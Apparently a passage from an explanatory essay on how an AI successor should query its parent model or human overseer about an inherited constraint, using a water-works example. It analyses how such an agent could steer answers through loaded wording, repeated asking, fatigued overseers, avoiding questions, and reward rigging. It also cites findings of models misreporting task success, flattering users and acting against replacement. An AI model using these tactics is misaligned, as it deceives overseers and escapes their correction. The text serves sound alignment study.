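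The successor can detect the second outcome by asking the parent or human to tell two cases apart before they rule on either. If the parent can't say which of two tanks contains breakdown products, even after the successor describes both, its ruling on them has no value.

It's harder to tell the first outcome from the third. The successor could ask for a reason that predates the question, such as one given in an old memo or an earlier decision. A respondent who can point to such a reason is probably reporting what the constraint meant. Otherwise, they may be deciding on the spot. People are good at inventing reasons afterwards, so a written record is better evidence than a memory.

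Some cases fall between these outcomes because the old concept was partly mistaken. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who blame the flu on miasma, or bad air, and an AI that knows about viruses. If ten guests fell ill with the flu after a party, these people would want the AI to say that miasma was present, because something real lies behind the pattern they call miasma. If someone had poisoned the guests instead, they would want it to say no. Christiano and colleagues regard the exact boundary as a question for philosophy rather than machine learning. At the water works, this example gives some support to reading "contaminated" as covering whatever made the 40 substances worth listing, but it doesn't settle whether that was the danger to fish or to people.

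### Reconciling the two ontologies in advance

Designers could also try to close the gap between the ontologies before any question comes up. One idea is to have the agent apply inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goals from its behaviour, to its own past. For example, an agent might collect diamonds while it believes in ancient Greek science, and then learn quantum physics. It would then replay its earlier behaviour and look for goals, stated in quantum terms, that would explain what it did.

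The objection is that this moves the translation problem into the model of behaviour. Suppose the water works' log did include one release with breakdown products. Either the parent didn't mind them, or it would have minded but couldn't detect them. To choose between these explanations, the successor needs to know what the parent could represent and how that relates to molecules, which is the translation it was looking for. Mindermann and Armstrong argue more generally, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that observing an agent's behaviour can't settle what it wants if nobody knows how rational it is. The method might still extend the old goal sensibly in some cases, but it needs assumptions that the log can't supply.

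A second approach repairs an agent's ontology only when a plan fails. *Dynamic Ontology Refinement* (McNeill, 2006), a doctoral thesis at Edinburgh, presents a system in which an agent makes a plan and carries it out by requesting services from other agents. If the plan fails, the agent asks them a few specific questions, finds where their ontologies differ, corrects its own and plans again. For example, an American agent may record money as an amount and an owner, while a European one also records the currency. The American agent can discover that it needs to record the currency without seeing the other's full ontology.

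McNeill's system shows that narrow questions can repair narrow gaps, but she assumes that the agents share most of their ontology and that those answering are honest and helpful. Her agent also believes what they tell it, without considering whose ontology is more likely to be right. A successor that did this could wrongly remove breakdown products from its ontology. The repair also starts only when a plan fails, and a forbidden release would not look like a failure to the water works.

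Janz and colleagues propose that two agents reconcile their ontologies through conversation before they start work. Each agent states the concepts implied by its data format. The agents then exchange descriptions, examples and counterexamples, ask a human expert if necessary, and generate a translator that runs as ordinary code. This is an early proposal, with illustrations but no tests. Its validation step, which applies directly to queries, is to translate each case into the other agent's terms and back, then compare the result with the original.

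At the water works, the successor would translate "water with breakdown products" into the parent's concepts as forty zeros, translate that back, and get "clean water". The mismatch would let it know, before asking anything, that the parent won't receive the question it intends. The successor has to start with its own description, because forty zeros translated into its concepts and back are still forty zeros, so no mismatch would appear.

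Janz and colleagues list four ways an agent can respond when it lacks a concept: refuse the concept, apply a fixed policy, ask a human, or extend its ontology to include it. They prefer the last where the descriptions are good enough, and require the agents to report any gap that no description can bridge. This seems reasonable for network data, but applying a constraint takes more than adding the missing concept. The parent could add breakdown products to its ontology as "substance 41", and every case would then translate into that ontology and back without loss. But the parent would still have no basis for deciding whether substance 41 belongs on the list of things to keep out of the river, so that question should go to a human.

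## What does it cost to keep the parent available, and when is a question worth asking?

A successor can ask its parent a question only if somebody has kept the parent running or stored it in a form that they can restart. Keeping it costs money every month, even when the successor asks nothing. Each question also keeps water waiting in the tank, uses computing time, and, if a human answers, takes some of that person's attention from other work. The operators of the water works have to decide whether keeping the parent is worth the monthly cost, and the successor has to decide whether another question is worth the delay and work it causes.

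### What the operators have to keep

The cheapest thing to keep is the parent's model weights, the long list of numbers that training produced. (These are unrelated to the weights on T1, T2 and T3.) In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic says it will store the weights of every model it releases to the public for at least as long as the company exists, and calls this a small, low-cost step. But it retires old models because the cost and complexity of serving them to the public grow roughly in line with their number. It made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but kept available to all paying users of its chat service. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company isn't committing to do this for every future model.

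A parent that answers one successor needs much less computing than a public model. In a LessWrong discussion, *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, one reader argued that most of the expense comes from computing for millions of users, so starting an old model once a month would cost very little unless the software it depends on was hard to install. Another expected occasional restarts to cost nearly as much as running the model full-time. The first reader seems closer to right in the case of the water works, where two questions may be enough.

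Keeping the software working could be a nuisance, though. The parent needs its instructions, its log and the kind of measurements it learned to read. If the works replaces the instrument that measures the 40 listed substances, the stored parent no longer gets the readings it needs to answer even easy questions. Someone has to maintain the old instrument or write a converter, and test it from time to time.

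Someone also has to protect the model weights from alteration and theft. *On model weight preservation* considers an AI that turns out to be dangerously good at building biological weapons or improving itself. Its developer should be able to destroy it quickly, and keeping the weights might be reckless, because an outsider could steal them or the AI could copy them out. This risk is unlikely to matter for a parent that only checks a list, but it could matter a good deal for one nearly as capable as its successor, which is also the parent most likely to understand the successor's questions.

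Storing the parent may also have a safety benefit. In Anthropic's tests, some Claude models took misaligned actions when they faced replacement and had no other way to respond. A model that expects its developer to store it has less reason to take such actions.

### Should the parent go on learning?

The operators could freeze the parent at the handover or let it continue to learn. A frozen parent gives steady answers, and most of the guarantees from learning theory assume a mentor whose policy doesn't change. But it will never learn what a breakdown product is. A parent that keeps learning might eventually understand the successor's chemistry, but its world model would have changed too. Its answers about "contaminated" would then depend on its translation of the old concept, which nobody has checked.

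If the parent is a language model, the operators can take a middle course by freezing its weights and having the successor explain breakdown products in each question. The parent can use the explanation for that answer and then lose it, so every question goes to the same parent. But the successor has to explain everything again each time, and the parent can't notice a pattern across questions. Suppose the parent would allow one salty release but object to the twentieth, because salt builds up in the river. With no memory of the first nineteen, it would allow all twenty unless the successor included the running total in its question.

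Freezing the parent seems the better default, with a human to handle questions that need fresh judgement. If the operators also want a parent that learns, they can keep a frozen copy beside it, give both the same cases and show a human any where they disagree. A disagreement wouldn't prove the learning copy wrong, since the operators let it learn so that some of its answers would improve.

### What a question takes from the person who answers

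Unlike a parent that is a computer program, a human overseer gets bored. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the programming agent approve 97 per cent of its requests for permission to run a command. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone proves little. The company therefore had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

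The testers weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check. Still, a rate this low is a problem for any scheme that depends on human answers. Suppose an overseer approves every release that the constraint allows but catches only some of those it forbids. A question about one of the thirty releases that only T3 forbids is worth 0.40 if the overseer is perfect, 0.07 if they catch 17 per cent, and 0.02 if they catch 5 per cent. For the ten releases with breakdown products, the successor would do better to hold the water than to obey an overseer who catches less than 55 per cent.

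Random checks also become less effective. A sample of 48 agreed releases had a 93 per cent chance of including some of the water with bacteria. If the person looking at the sample notices only 13.6 per cent of the bad cases, the chance of finding any falls to about 29 per cent. Each extra question therefore makes later answers less reliable, though the effect isn't visible on the day. It may also lead the respondent to stop answering altogether. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had either run the agent with permission requests switched off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

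People seem to pay more attention to bigger questions. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval, although plans may be wrong more often than single commands, which could also explain the rejections. Still, "What did you want to keep out of the river, and why?" is more like a plan than a permission request, and it makes sense for the successor to ask a few questions of that kind rather than make forty permission requests.

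Delay is easier to reduce. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model several agents that share one person, who is only sometimes available and answers one question at a time. They assign a separate penalty to each period that a task stays unfinished, each search of the records, each notification and each answer. They find that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking sooner, since the person can answer while the agent continues working. The successor has 960 agreed releases to make, so if it asks about the other 40 on the first day, waiting for the answer may barely delay its work.

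### The rule for one question

Let p be the probability that the constraint forbids a release, L the loss if it does, G the gain if it doesn't, and c the price of asking. Suppose for now that the answer will be correct. The successor's three choices are then worth

- release at once: (1 − p)G − pL
- hold: 0
- ask first: (1 − p)G − c

If releasing is the best alternative to asking, subtracting the first line from the third shows that the successor should ask when pL > c, where pL is the chance of error times the loss. If holding is the best alternative, it should ask when (1 − p)G > c, because the answer could let it release water that it would otherwise have kept in the tank.

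With G = 1 and L = 20, as at the water works, the most that a question about a single release can be worth is:

| Chance that the release is forbidden | Best choice without asking | Value of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | release | 0.02 |
| 2% (the thirty) | release | 0.40 |
| 4.8% | either | 0.95 |
| 10% (the ten) | hold | 0.90 |
| 50% | hold | 0.50 |
| 99% | hold | 0.01 |

The value is highest at 4.8 per cent, where the successor has no preference between releasing and holding. It is lower at 50 per cent, where the successor is most uncertain about the constraint but already knows that it should hold. The right-hand column is also the successor's expected regret, which is how much worse, on average, it will do with its best guess than with the answer. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) uses expected regret to model when people ask a question instead of acting.

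Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply a more general version of the rule to language-model agents. Let V(b) be the expected value of the best action when the agent's beliefs are b, and let b_y be its beliefs after it hears answer y to question q. Then

VoI(q) = Σ P(y) · V(b_y) − V(b)

where the sum runs over the possible answers. The agent asks the question with the largest value after subtracting its price, and stops asking when no question is worth more than it costs.

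The usual alternative is to ask whenever confidence falls below some threshold, but a threshold doesn't account for the stakes. In one of Dong and colleagues' tests, naming the right animal is worth 1 and naming the right disease is worth 10. An agent that is 90 per cent sure in both cases has ten times as much to gain from another question about the disease, but a single threshold treats both cases the same. They compared their rule with the best hand-tuned alternatives on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flights and shopping, with several different penalties per question. Their rule did as well or better in 18 of 20 comparisons, without tuning.

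Stating penalties in a prompt may not be enough to make a model adjust to them. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) told an assistant how many points it would lose for each question and each word of its answer. When they only put these penalties in the prompt, the models they tried failed to adjust, even with instructions to reason about which action would score best. After training on conversations with many different penalties, the assistant did adjust, including to penalties that were not in its training. The main model had only nine billion parameters, so newer models may adjust more readily to a stated penalty. Designers should test this before they rely on a successor that has only been told that a forbidden release carries a penalty of 20.

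### One answer for thirty releases

So far the rule has valued each question only by the release it concerns, which badly undervalues questions about meaning. If the successor asks about one of the thirty releases, it learns whether T3 is right, which settles all thirty, so the question is worth 30 × 0.40 = 12.

A question about one of the ten is worth more, at 18.6. With probability 0.90 the answer is yes, which means T1 is right and all 40 releases can go ahead, so the expected value of asking is 36. If it asked nothing, the successor would release the thirty and hold the ten, which is worth 17.4.

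| Question about | Value for that release alone | Value for all 40 releases |
|---|---|---|
| one of the thirty | 0.40 | 12.0 |
| one of the ten | 0.90 | 18.6 |

Now suppose that each question subtracts 1 from the successor's total. A successor that counts case by case values the questions at 0.40 and 0.90, both less than 1, so it never asks and ends up with 17.4. A successor that counts all 40 releases asks 1.1 questions on average and ends up with 37.3 after the subtraction. Both apply the same rule correctly, but the first gets less than half as much because it leaves 39 releases out of the sum. The gap grows if the works will go on making such releases next year.

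Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, have a model of chatbots that makes the same point in an extreme form. A user has n yes-or-no preferences, and she belongs to one of two groups with opposite tastes, though each of her preferences may differ from her group's with some small probability. The chatbot asks about k of the preferences and guesses the rest. If it guesses B of them wrong, the user's utility is

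U = n − k − B

The penalty for asking a question therefore cancels the gain from learning the preference it asks about, so a question raises U only if the answer helps the chatbot predict the user's other preferences. Suppose there are 100 preferences, two equally common groups of users, and a 10 per cent chance that any one of a user's preferences differs from their group's. With no questions, the chatbot gets half the preferences right and U is 50. With one question, it can usually tell which group the user belongs to, and U rises to about 81.

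A second reason not to count case by case applies when several agents share one overseer. Wang and colleagues prove that no policy based on each task separately is optimal, because the question that should go first depends on all the others in the queue. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07 per cent of the lowest possible, and 18 to 31 per cent below that of three common rules for asking. But every task in their model has its own missing fact, so an answer never settles more than one task. A method that also accounted for answers that settle several tasks would presumably save more.

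The figures of 12 and 18.6 depend on the right meaning being on the successor's list. It may not be, so the successor should use part of the saving to ask a second question, about one of the thirty, even when the first answer seems to have settled everything.

### REVOIR

A language model doesn't come with a list like T1, T2 and T3, so it needs some way to estimate these values in ordinary conversation. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built a system called REVOIR to do this. It treats a conversation as an assistance game, and at each turn it works as follows:

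1. A language model proposes several things the user might have meant and scores how well each one fits the conversation so far. The scores become probabilities.
2. To value acting, the system drafts an action and rates it against each possible meaning. If the user will be able to correct it, the system also simulates the correction and counts what a second attempt would be worth.
3. To value asking, it drafts some questions, simulates the user's answer under each possible meaning, updates the probabilities, and estimates what acting would be worth after that.
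4. It asks if asking has the higher value, and otherwise acts.

If R(b) is the expected reward from acting on beliefs b, the two values are roughly

value of acting = R(b) + E[R(b′) − price of a correction]

value of asking = E[value of acting on b″ − price of the question and answer]

where b′ is what the system would believe after a correction and b″ what it would believe after an answer. If the user can't correct it, the second part of the value of acting disappears.

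Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on simulated household tasks, such as making an omelette for someone who wants non-dairy milk but hasn't said so. When its prompt included examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the hidden preferences, about 6 percentage points more than an agent that always asked. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied 50 to 52 per cent, about the same as the agent that always asked, with one-eleventh as many questions. The examples therefore explain some of the improvement but not the saving in questions.

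In a second test, on ambiguous factual questions, the researchers compared REVOIR with two other versions: one that asked questions only to reduce its uncertainty about what the user meant, and one based on an uncertainty threshold. With GPT-5.4-mini, both were about as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions when the user couldn't correct the answer. Both kept asking about differences that wouldn't have changed the answer much.

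They also tried ordinary reasoning agents, which think in writing before each step but don't calculate the value of a question. When these agents used more reasoning effort, they generally asked for less clarification, and their answers didn't consistently improve. The researchers infer that the agents used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to decide whether to ask. A water works that gave its successor more thinking time might therefore get a more elaborate case for T1 and fewer questions about it.

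REVOIR is limited here because its users were simulated and it looks only one question ahead. If a release needs two separate permissions, each with a 50% chance of being granted, getting the first still leaves a 50% chance that the release is forbidden, so the successor would keep holding the water. A one-step calculation therefore gives either question a value of zero, even though asking both could free the water. REVOIR also values a question by the current request, so someone would have to give it all 40 releases as one request before it could calculate the 12 or the 18.6.

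### Corrections that come too late

Most clarification methods assume that the conversation ends once the assistant acts. REVOIR doesn't, and it adapted sensibly when users could correct it. With a small Llama model, it was the only method that needed less clarification in total, counting both questions and corrections.

Suppose that the works could pump a forbidden release back out of the river with no harm done. The successor could then make one of the thirty releases without asking first, and it would need a correction in 2 per cent of cases. If a correction takes as much work as a question, acting first takes a fiftieth of the work on average, because the successor would otherwise ask every time but needs a correction only when it is wrong.

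Nobody can pump the water back, so a correction can't undo the loss of 20 and can only inform later decisions. If the parent inspected the first of the thirty releases immediately and objected, the successor could hold the other 29. Learning this way has an expected loss of 0.02 × 20 = 0.40, so on this measure alone the successor should release first whenever asking would mean a loss of more than 0.40.

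That conclusion looks wrong, for two reasons. First, the works' own records show no violation after a forbidden release, so an inspection of this kind won't happen unless the operators arrange it, and the other 29 have to wait until it does. Second, the sum treats 20 as a loss the successor may choose to accept. The people who set a constraint usually meant to rule the act out, and if so, the successor shouldn't contaminate the river even once to learn what "contaminated" means.

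Designers who use REVOIR for irreversible actions would have to add the harm to the calculation themselves, because in the question-answering test an answer that the user rejects earns nothing and the conversation continues. The system also estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the probability of the most likely meaning. If T1 has a probability of 0.90, the estimate is 10 per cent. A successor that had considered only T1 would expect no corrections.

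### Loading the parent on demand, or keeping a record

The operators may not need to keep the parent running. They could store it and start it when the successor has something to ask. Suppose that starting it costs 10 and each question after that costs almost nothing. No single release would justify starting it, but the 40 together would, because the answers add 21 to their expected value. So the successor should collect its questions and ask them in one session before the tank fills up. Storage also lets the successor ask questions that nobody has thought of yet, so it is the best substitute if the operators can keep the old software working.

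A record of past rulings takes even fewer resources. It never changes, and consulting it takes almost no effort. But it covers only cases that came up, and the water works' log fits T1, T2 and T3 equally well. An automated check can also infer too much from a record. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the automated check it used in place of a human approver missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped, and that in most of the misses the engineers examined, the check detected the danger but interpreted an earlier approval too broadly and treated it as permission.

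The operators could make a better record before they retire the parent. Anthropic interviews its models before retirement about their development and use, and stores the transcripts with the model weights. The operators could ask the parent about unusual water as well as its own history, and ask for its reasons along with its rulings, but the interview would cover only the kinds of water they thought of. Anthropic also warns that a model's answers can depend on the context and on how much the model trusts that the interview is genuine, so it would be wise to ask the important questions several times in different settings.

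### The pseudo-genie

The last substitute is to predict what the respondent would say and occasionally check with them. This can work better than it sounds because fatigue doesn't affect a predictor. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the automated check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands that people had mostly approved. It returns control to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. But this safeguard can't catch a dangerous action that the check wrongly approves, because only blocks trigger it.

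While arguing with Eliezer Yudkowsky in the comments on Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, Paul Christiano proposed a "pseudo-genie". The article uses "genie" for an AI that carries out limited orders and can consult its user before and during the work. Whenever a genie would consult a human, the pseudo-genie does so only with a small probability. Otherwise it predicts the human's response and acts as if it had received it. Christiano thought something like this would be necessary, because a genie that involves a human in every longer-term decision soon becomes impractical.

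Christiano's weaker claim is that the pseudo-genie will fail catastrophically only if its prediction is inaccurate or the real genie would have failed too. His stronger claim is that, if the human behaves sensibly, a catastrophic failure would require a prediction that is obviously and badly wrong. He expected prediction errors but thought most would be harmless. A predictor doesn't need a full account of human values to know that its user wouldn't give an order that leads to her own death. He worried, though, that an AI might make very strange predictions if it suspected it was in a simulation where an adversary was about to replace the human.

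Yudkowsky mostly accepted the weak claim, but he expected prediction to fail just where it mattered most, for nearly any genie that people would want to build. He gave several reasons:

- A human who has really answered 99 questions may answer the hundredth differently from one who never saw them, because the pseudo-genie only simulated them.
- A prediction can be reasonable and still be obviously wrong to the human. He imagined ten barrels that only the human can see into. Nine contain red balls, and each time the human says "red". The tenth contains white balls. The AI predicts "red", as any good modeller would, and the human is appalled.
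- Small errors can add up. Suppose there is something important that the human would say in about one round out of 100. In any single round, the best prediction is that she won't say it. Over 100 rounds the pseudo-genie never hears it, and that could be a catastrophe.

If the rounds are independent, there is about a 63 per cent chance that a real human would have objected at least once. A pseudo-genie could reduce this problem by sampling its predictions in proportion to their probability, so that it sometimes simulates an objection. That doesn't help with the barrels, where the predictor has no reason to expect an objection. Yudkowsky also expected Christiano to reply that a good predictor would predict the objection by the hundredth round. He answered that a predictor with partial coverage might not, and that a slow decline may have no final round at which anyone is due to object.

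The water works is closer to Yudkowsky's barrels. The parent has approved every release that contained no listed substance, so a predictor trained on the log predicts approval for all 40 disputed releases. Suppose the overseer would forbid the ten with breakdown products, and the successor has a 5 per cent chance of asking her about each disputed release. She then has only a 40 per cent chance of seeing any of the ten, and on average 7.6 of them go into the river.

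At that rate the successor asks about two of the 40 releases on average. If it instead asked one question about the ten and one about the thirty before making any of those releases, none of the ten would reach the river. It would use a real answer for the first release of each new kind, and predictions only for later releases of the same kind. It would still need some random checks to catch differences it hasn't noticed.

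## Could the successor manipulate the questions or the answers?

These calculations assume that the successor asks fairly. But it has a stake in the answer, because an allowed release is worth 1 and a held one is worth nothing. It also writes the questions, chooses when to send them, and usually knows more about the water than the respondent does. A slanted question can get the wrong answer even if the respondent understands it perfectly, which is a separate problem from an honest question losing its meaning in translation.

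### Where influence can enter

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) lists ways an agent that learns its values by asking people questions could get the answers it wanted. The list below applies these to the water works and adds two more, choosing the order of the questions and asking repeatedly.

- Cases: the successor can ask about the disputed releases that are most likely to win approval, then generalise from the answers. Armstrong mentions the trolley problem. People react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train onto one person and to pushing someone in front of it, though the two cases are formally similar. An agent that has to generalise from examples could present whichever one points the way it prefers.
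- Wording: it can ask a leading question, or use a word that the respondent understands differently.
- Order and timing: it can put the doubtful request after fifty harmless ones, or wait until the overseer is tired. Anthropic's paid testers refused dangerous commands less often as a session went on.
- Choice of respondent: it can take every question about new chemistry to the parent, which approves anything free of the 40 listed substances.
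- Repetition: it can ask again after a no. If a respondent wrongly approves a forbidden release 5 per cent of the time, and the answers are independent, twenty attempts have about a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one yes.
- The respondent or the channel: it can change what the overseer believes or wants, or offer her a bribe. In the extreme case, it can take over the communication channel and answer its own question.

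A successor can't entirely avoid influencing the answers, since its questions must have some wording and some order. How the successor came to use that wording and order matters more.

### Steering that nobody intended

In *User manipulation*, Yudkowsky points out that an agent which takes instructions will expect more success if its user gives it easier ones, unless its designers prevent this. His *User maximization*, from 2016, gives the example of an AI told to maximise the probability that it carries out the user's instructions. If the AI's actions can affect those instructions, its designers have told it to get easier instructions out of the user. A water works that told its successor to maximise the number of approved releases would make the same mistake.

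The successor could manipulate the answer deliberately, by predicting how the overseer would respond to several wordings and choosing the one most likely to get a yes. Training can also produce this behaviour in a system that doesn't plan it. Suppose a neutral wording gets a yes 50 per cent of the time and a loaded wording gets one 90 per cent of the time. The successor starts out using each equally often, and each round of training makes it use each wording in proportion to the number of yeses that wording got in the last round. After five rounds, 95 per cent of its questions use the loaded wording.

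An inspector who reads the successor's plans might catch deliberate steering, but would find no such plan here, even though the effect on the river is the same.

### Motivated value selection

Armstrong calls the deliberate kind motivated value selection. An agent that is still learning its values already has some, and it may use them to influence what it learns. In his example, an agent thinks it equally likely that it should bake cakes or that it should kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which is right before it acts.

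Suppose the AI has worked out that the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will then value only cakes and bake one, which is worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it will keep giving equal weight to cakes and deaths and cause three deaths, which it values at half of 3, or 1.5. So it doesn't ask, which Armstrong compares to plausible deniability. If cakes had been easier to make than deaths, it would have been very keen to ask.

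The agent's mistake is that it knows what it would learn but hasn't changed its values to match. Ordinary beliefs shouldn't work like this, because someone who is certain that tomorrow's evidence will convince her ought to be convinced already. Armstrong wants the same to hold for values:

E[P(C(u) | a)] = P(C(u))

C(u) is the claim that u is the correct utility function, and a is any action, including not asking. An answer may move the probability of C(u) from 0.5 to 0 or 1, but no action can raise or lower it on average. He calls this conservation of expected ethics.

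He then shows that it isn't enough. Suppose the agent doesn't yet know whether cakes or deaths are easier to produce, and expects to hear that the harder one is right. The probability that cakes are right stays at one half whether it asks or not, so the equation holds. But asking lowers its expected score from 1.5 to 1, and it still avoids the question. The equation therefore also has to hold given any fact h that the agent might learn:

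E[P(C(u) | h, a)] = P(C(u) | h)

Armstrong doesn't know how to build an agent that satisfies this, and suspects that the condition may be too strict to be useful. His alternative is to compensate the agent whenever its values change. If it switches from utility function u to v, its new utility is

v − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u)

plus a constant carried over from earlier changes. Here u→v means that the switch goes through, and u→u means that something blocks it. The agent gives up what it expects to gain under v and gets back what it would have expected under u, so it has no reason to hasten the change or prevent it.

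This is a version of the indifference that Soares and colleagues tested, and it shares the weakness of giving the agent no reason to keep its updating machinery intact. Armstrong adds that such an agent will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now. If the overseer announced that breakdown products would count as contamination from Monday, an indifferent successor that had been following T1 would release all of that water on Sunday.

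### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a goal while pursuing it. Its running example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1.

They treat a learning process as a rule that turns a complete history of actions and observations into probabilities for different reward functions, and define two properties:

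- Riggable: the agent's choice of actions can change the reward function that it will learn on average. If no choice of actions can do this, the process is unriggable.
- Uninfluenceable: the right reward function depends only on what the environment is like, and the agent's observations just help it find out.

In symbols, a process is uninfluenceable if

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

where R is a reward function, h is the history, and the sum runs over the possible environments μ. The history affects R only through what it reveals about μ.

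The same child can have any of these learning processes, depending on the parents:

| What the child believes about the parents | Kind of learning |
|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
| Each answers independently, and either answer is equally likely | Unriggable, but not uninfluenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |

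In the last row, the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. In the middle row, asking the mother leads to each career as often as asking the father does, so the child can't make any career more likely by choosing whom to ask. But when the parents disagree, the career still depends on which of them the child asked.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small simulated world, with a pile of money for a banker, a stethoscope for a doctor, and a penalty of 0.1 per move. They counted the mother's answer as correct. In one test, the agent knew that the mother would say "banker", but still walked over to hear her say it before collecting the money, and so earned 9.5 instead of 9.9. In another, it knew that both parents would say "doctor". It asked neither, so it still gave the two careers equal weight, and it took the money. It valued this at 4.9, but the correct reward was −0.1, and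 going straight to the stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

A successor could avoid asking questions for the same reason. Suppose it can predict that the overseer will forbid the thirty releases that only T3 forbids, but it updates its weights only on answers it has received. Until it asks, it values each of those releases at 0.58, for a total of 17.4. If the overseer said no, it would have to hold them all. So it releases the water without asking, and its records contain no ruling that it broke.

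An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward so that it earns a point when its own side loses. The process is unriggable because the odds that the agent will be rewarded for a white win are even whether or not it does this. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the reward.

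Even uninfluenceable learning protects only the meaning of the goal. A successor whose goal includes receiving no complaints from the overseer can know exactly what it is supposed to do and still have a reason to influence her.

### One release and two wordings

The two wordings from the training example show how this affects the answers at the water works. Suppose a release of a new kind is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden. With the neutral wording, the overseer always answers correctly, so she says yes half the time. With the loaded wording, she says yes whenever the release is allowed and 80 per cent of the time when it's forbidden, so she says yes 90 per cent of the time overall.

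| Wording | Chance of a yes | Chance that the release is allowed after a yes | Value if a yes makes the release permitted | Value if a yes is evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50% | 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loaded | 90% | 56% | 0.9 | 0 |

If the successor believes that a yes makes the release permitted, it prefers the loaded wording, which it values at 0.9. But if "contaminated" had a definite meaning all along, the real average value of that wording is 0.5 − 0.4 × 20 = −7.5.

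Now suppose that the successor treats the answer as evidence about a fixed fact and knows how biased the loaded wording is. After a loaded yes, there is still a 44 per cent chance that the release is forbidden, so the successor holds the water. It would also hold the water after a no, so the loaded question was a waste of time. Its average belief that the release is permitted doesn't move either. It has a 0.9 chance of hearing a yes, which raises that belief to 0.556, and a no lowers it to zero, so the average is 0.9 × 0.556, or 0.5.

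The successor must allow for the bias that loaded wording introduces. If it knew the loaded wording got more approvals but still took every yes at face value, it could raise its expected belief from 0.5 to 0.9 just by choosing that wording, which is rigging. It could estimate the bias by trying both wordings on old cases with known answers, but people may be easier to lead in unfamiliar cases.

### When the answer is itself the rule

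This creates a problem for the proposal to let the parent's answer define the constraint, which was meant to keep a successor asking after it had learned all it could. If the parent's yes makes a release permissible, even a biased yes can't be wrong about whether the release is permissible. The successor is then in the same position as the agent that prefers the loaded wording.

The designers could require both a yes and a favourable estimate of what the constraint means. A yes to a loaded question would then fail the second test, with an estimate of 56 per cent. But this works only while the successor is in real doubt. Suppose it is 99.9 per cent sure that a release is allowed, and that the overseer answers the neutral wording wrongly 5 per cent of the time. The successor would then value the neutral wording at about 0.95 and the loaded wording at about 0.98, because the loaded wording prevents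 the overseer from wrongly refusing. If the successor is confident but wrong, it will use the loaded wording to get past the overseer, who could have corrected it.

Another option is to make the rule depend on an answer that the successor can't affect. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that must maximise whatever reward is written in an envelope. If the goal is what someone wrote there an hour ago, the agent can't influence it. If the goal is what the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the note itself. But if the goal is what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, the agent again can't influence it, because a note it writes is no evidence of what would have been there without it. They show that this kind of counterfactual can make any learning process uninfluenceable.

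At the water works, the rule could be "Release only what the overseer would have approved if the successor had never contacted her." Nobody would ever observe that decision, so the successor would have to predict it, which brings in all the problems of the pseudo-genie. The rule also removes helpful influence along with the harmful kind, because the overseer wouldn't have heard the successor's explanation of breakdown products.

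Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. To avoid this, designers have to decide a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent", and an ontology shift can make both definitions unclear.

### What training on approval has taught language models

Steering can emerge from training, even when no reward is designed to encourage deception. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examined ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method that trains a model to give answers people rate highly. On a programming task, the models learned to write partly incorrect programs that still passed all the evaluators' tests. These programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that people usually check for.

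Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama model on approval from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see the tool, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users asked for support with harmful plans. Even when only 2 per cent of them were gullible enough to reward encouragement, the model learned to identify those users and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

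Williams and colleagues also read the model's written reasoning. It nearly always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good, and it sometimes included open plans to deceive. They don't treat this as proof of intent, because written reasoning may not reflect what drives the model's answers. The training may have rewarded the behaviour and distorted the reasoning to fit.

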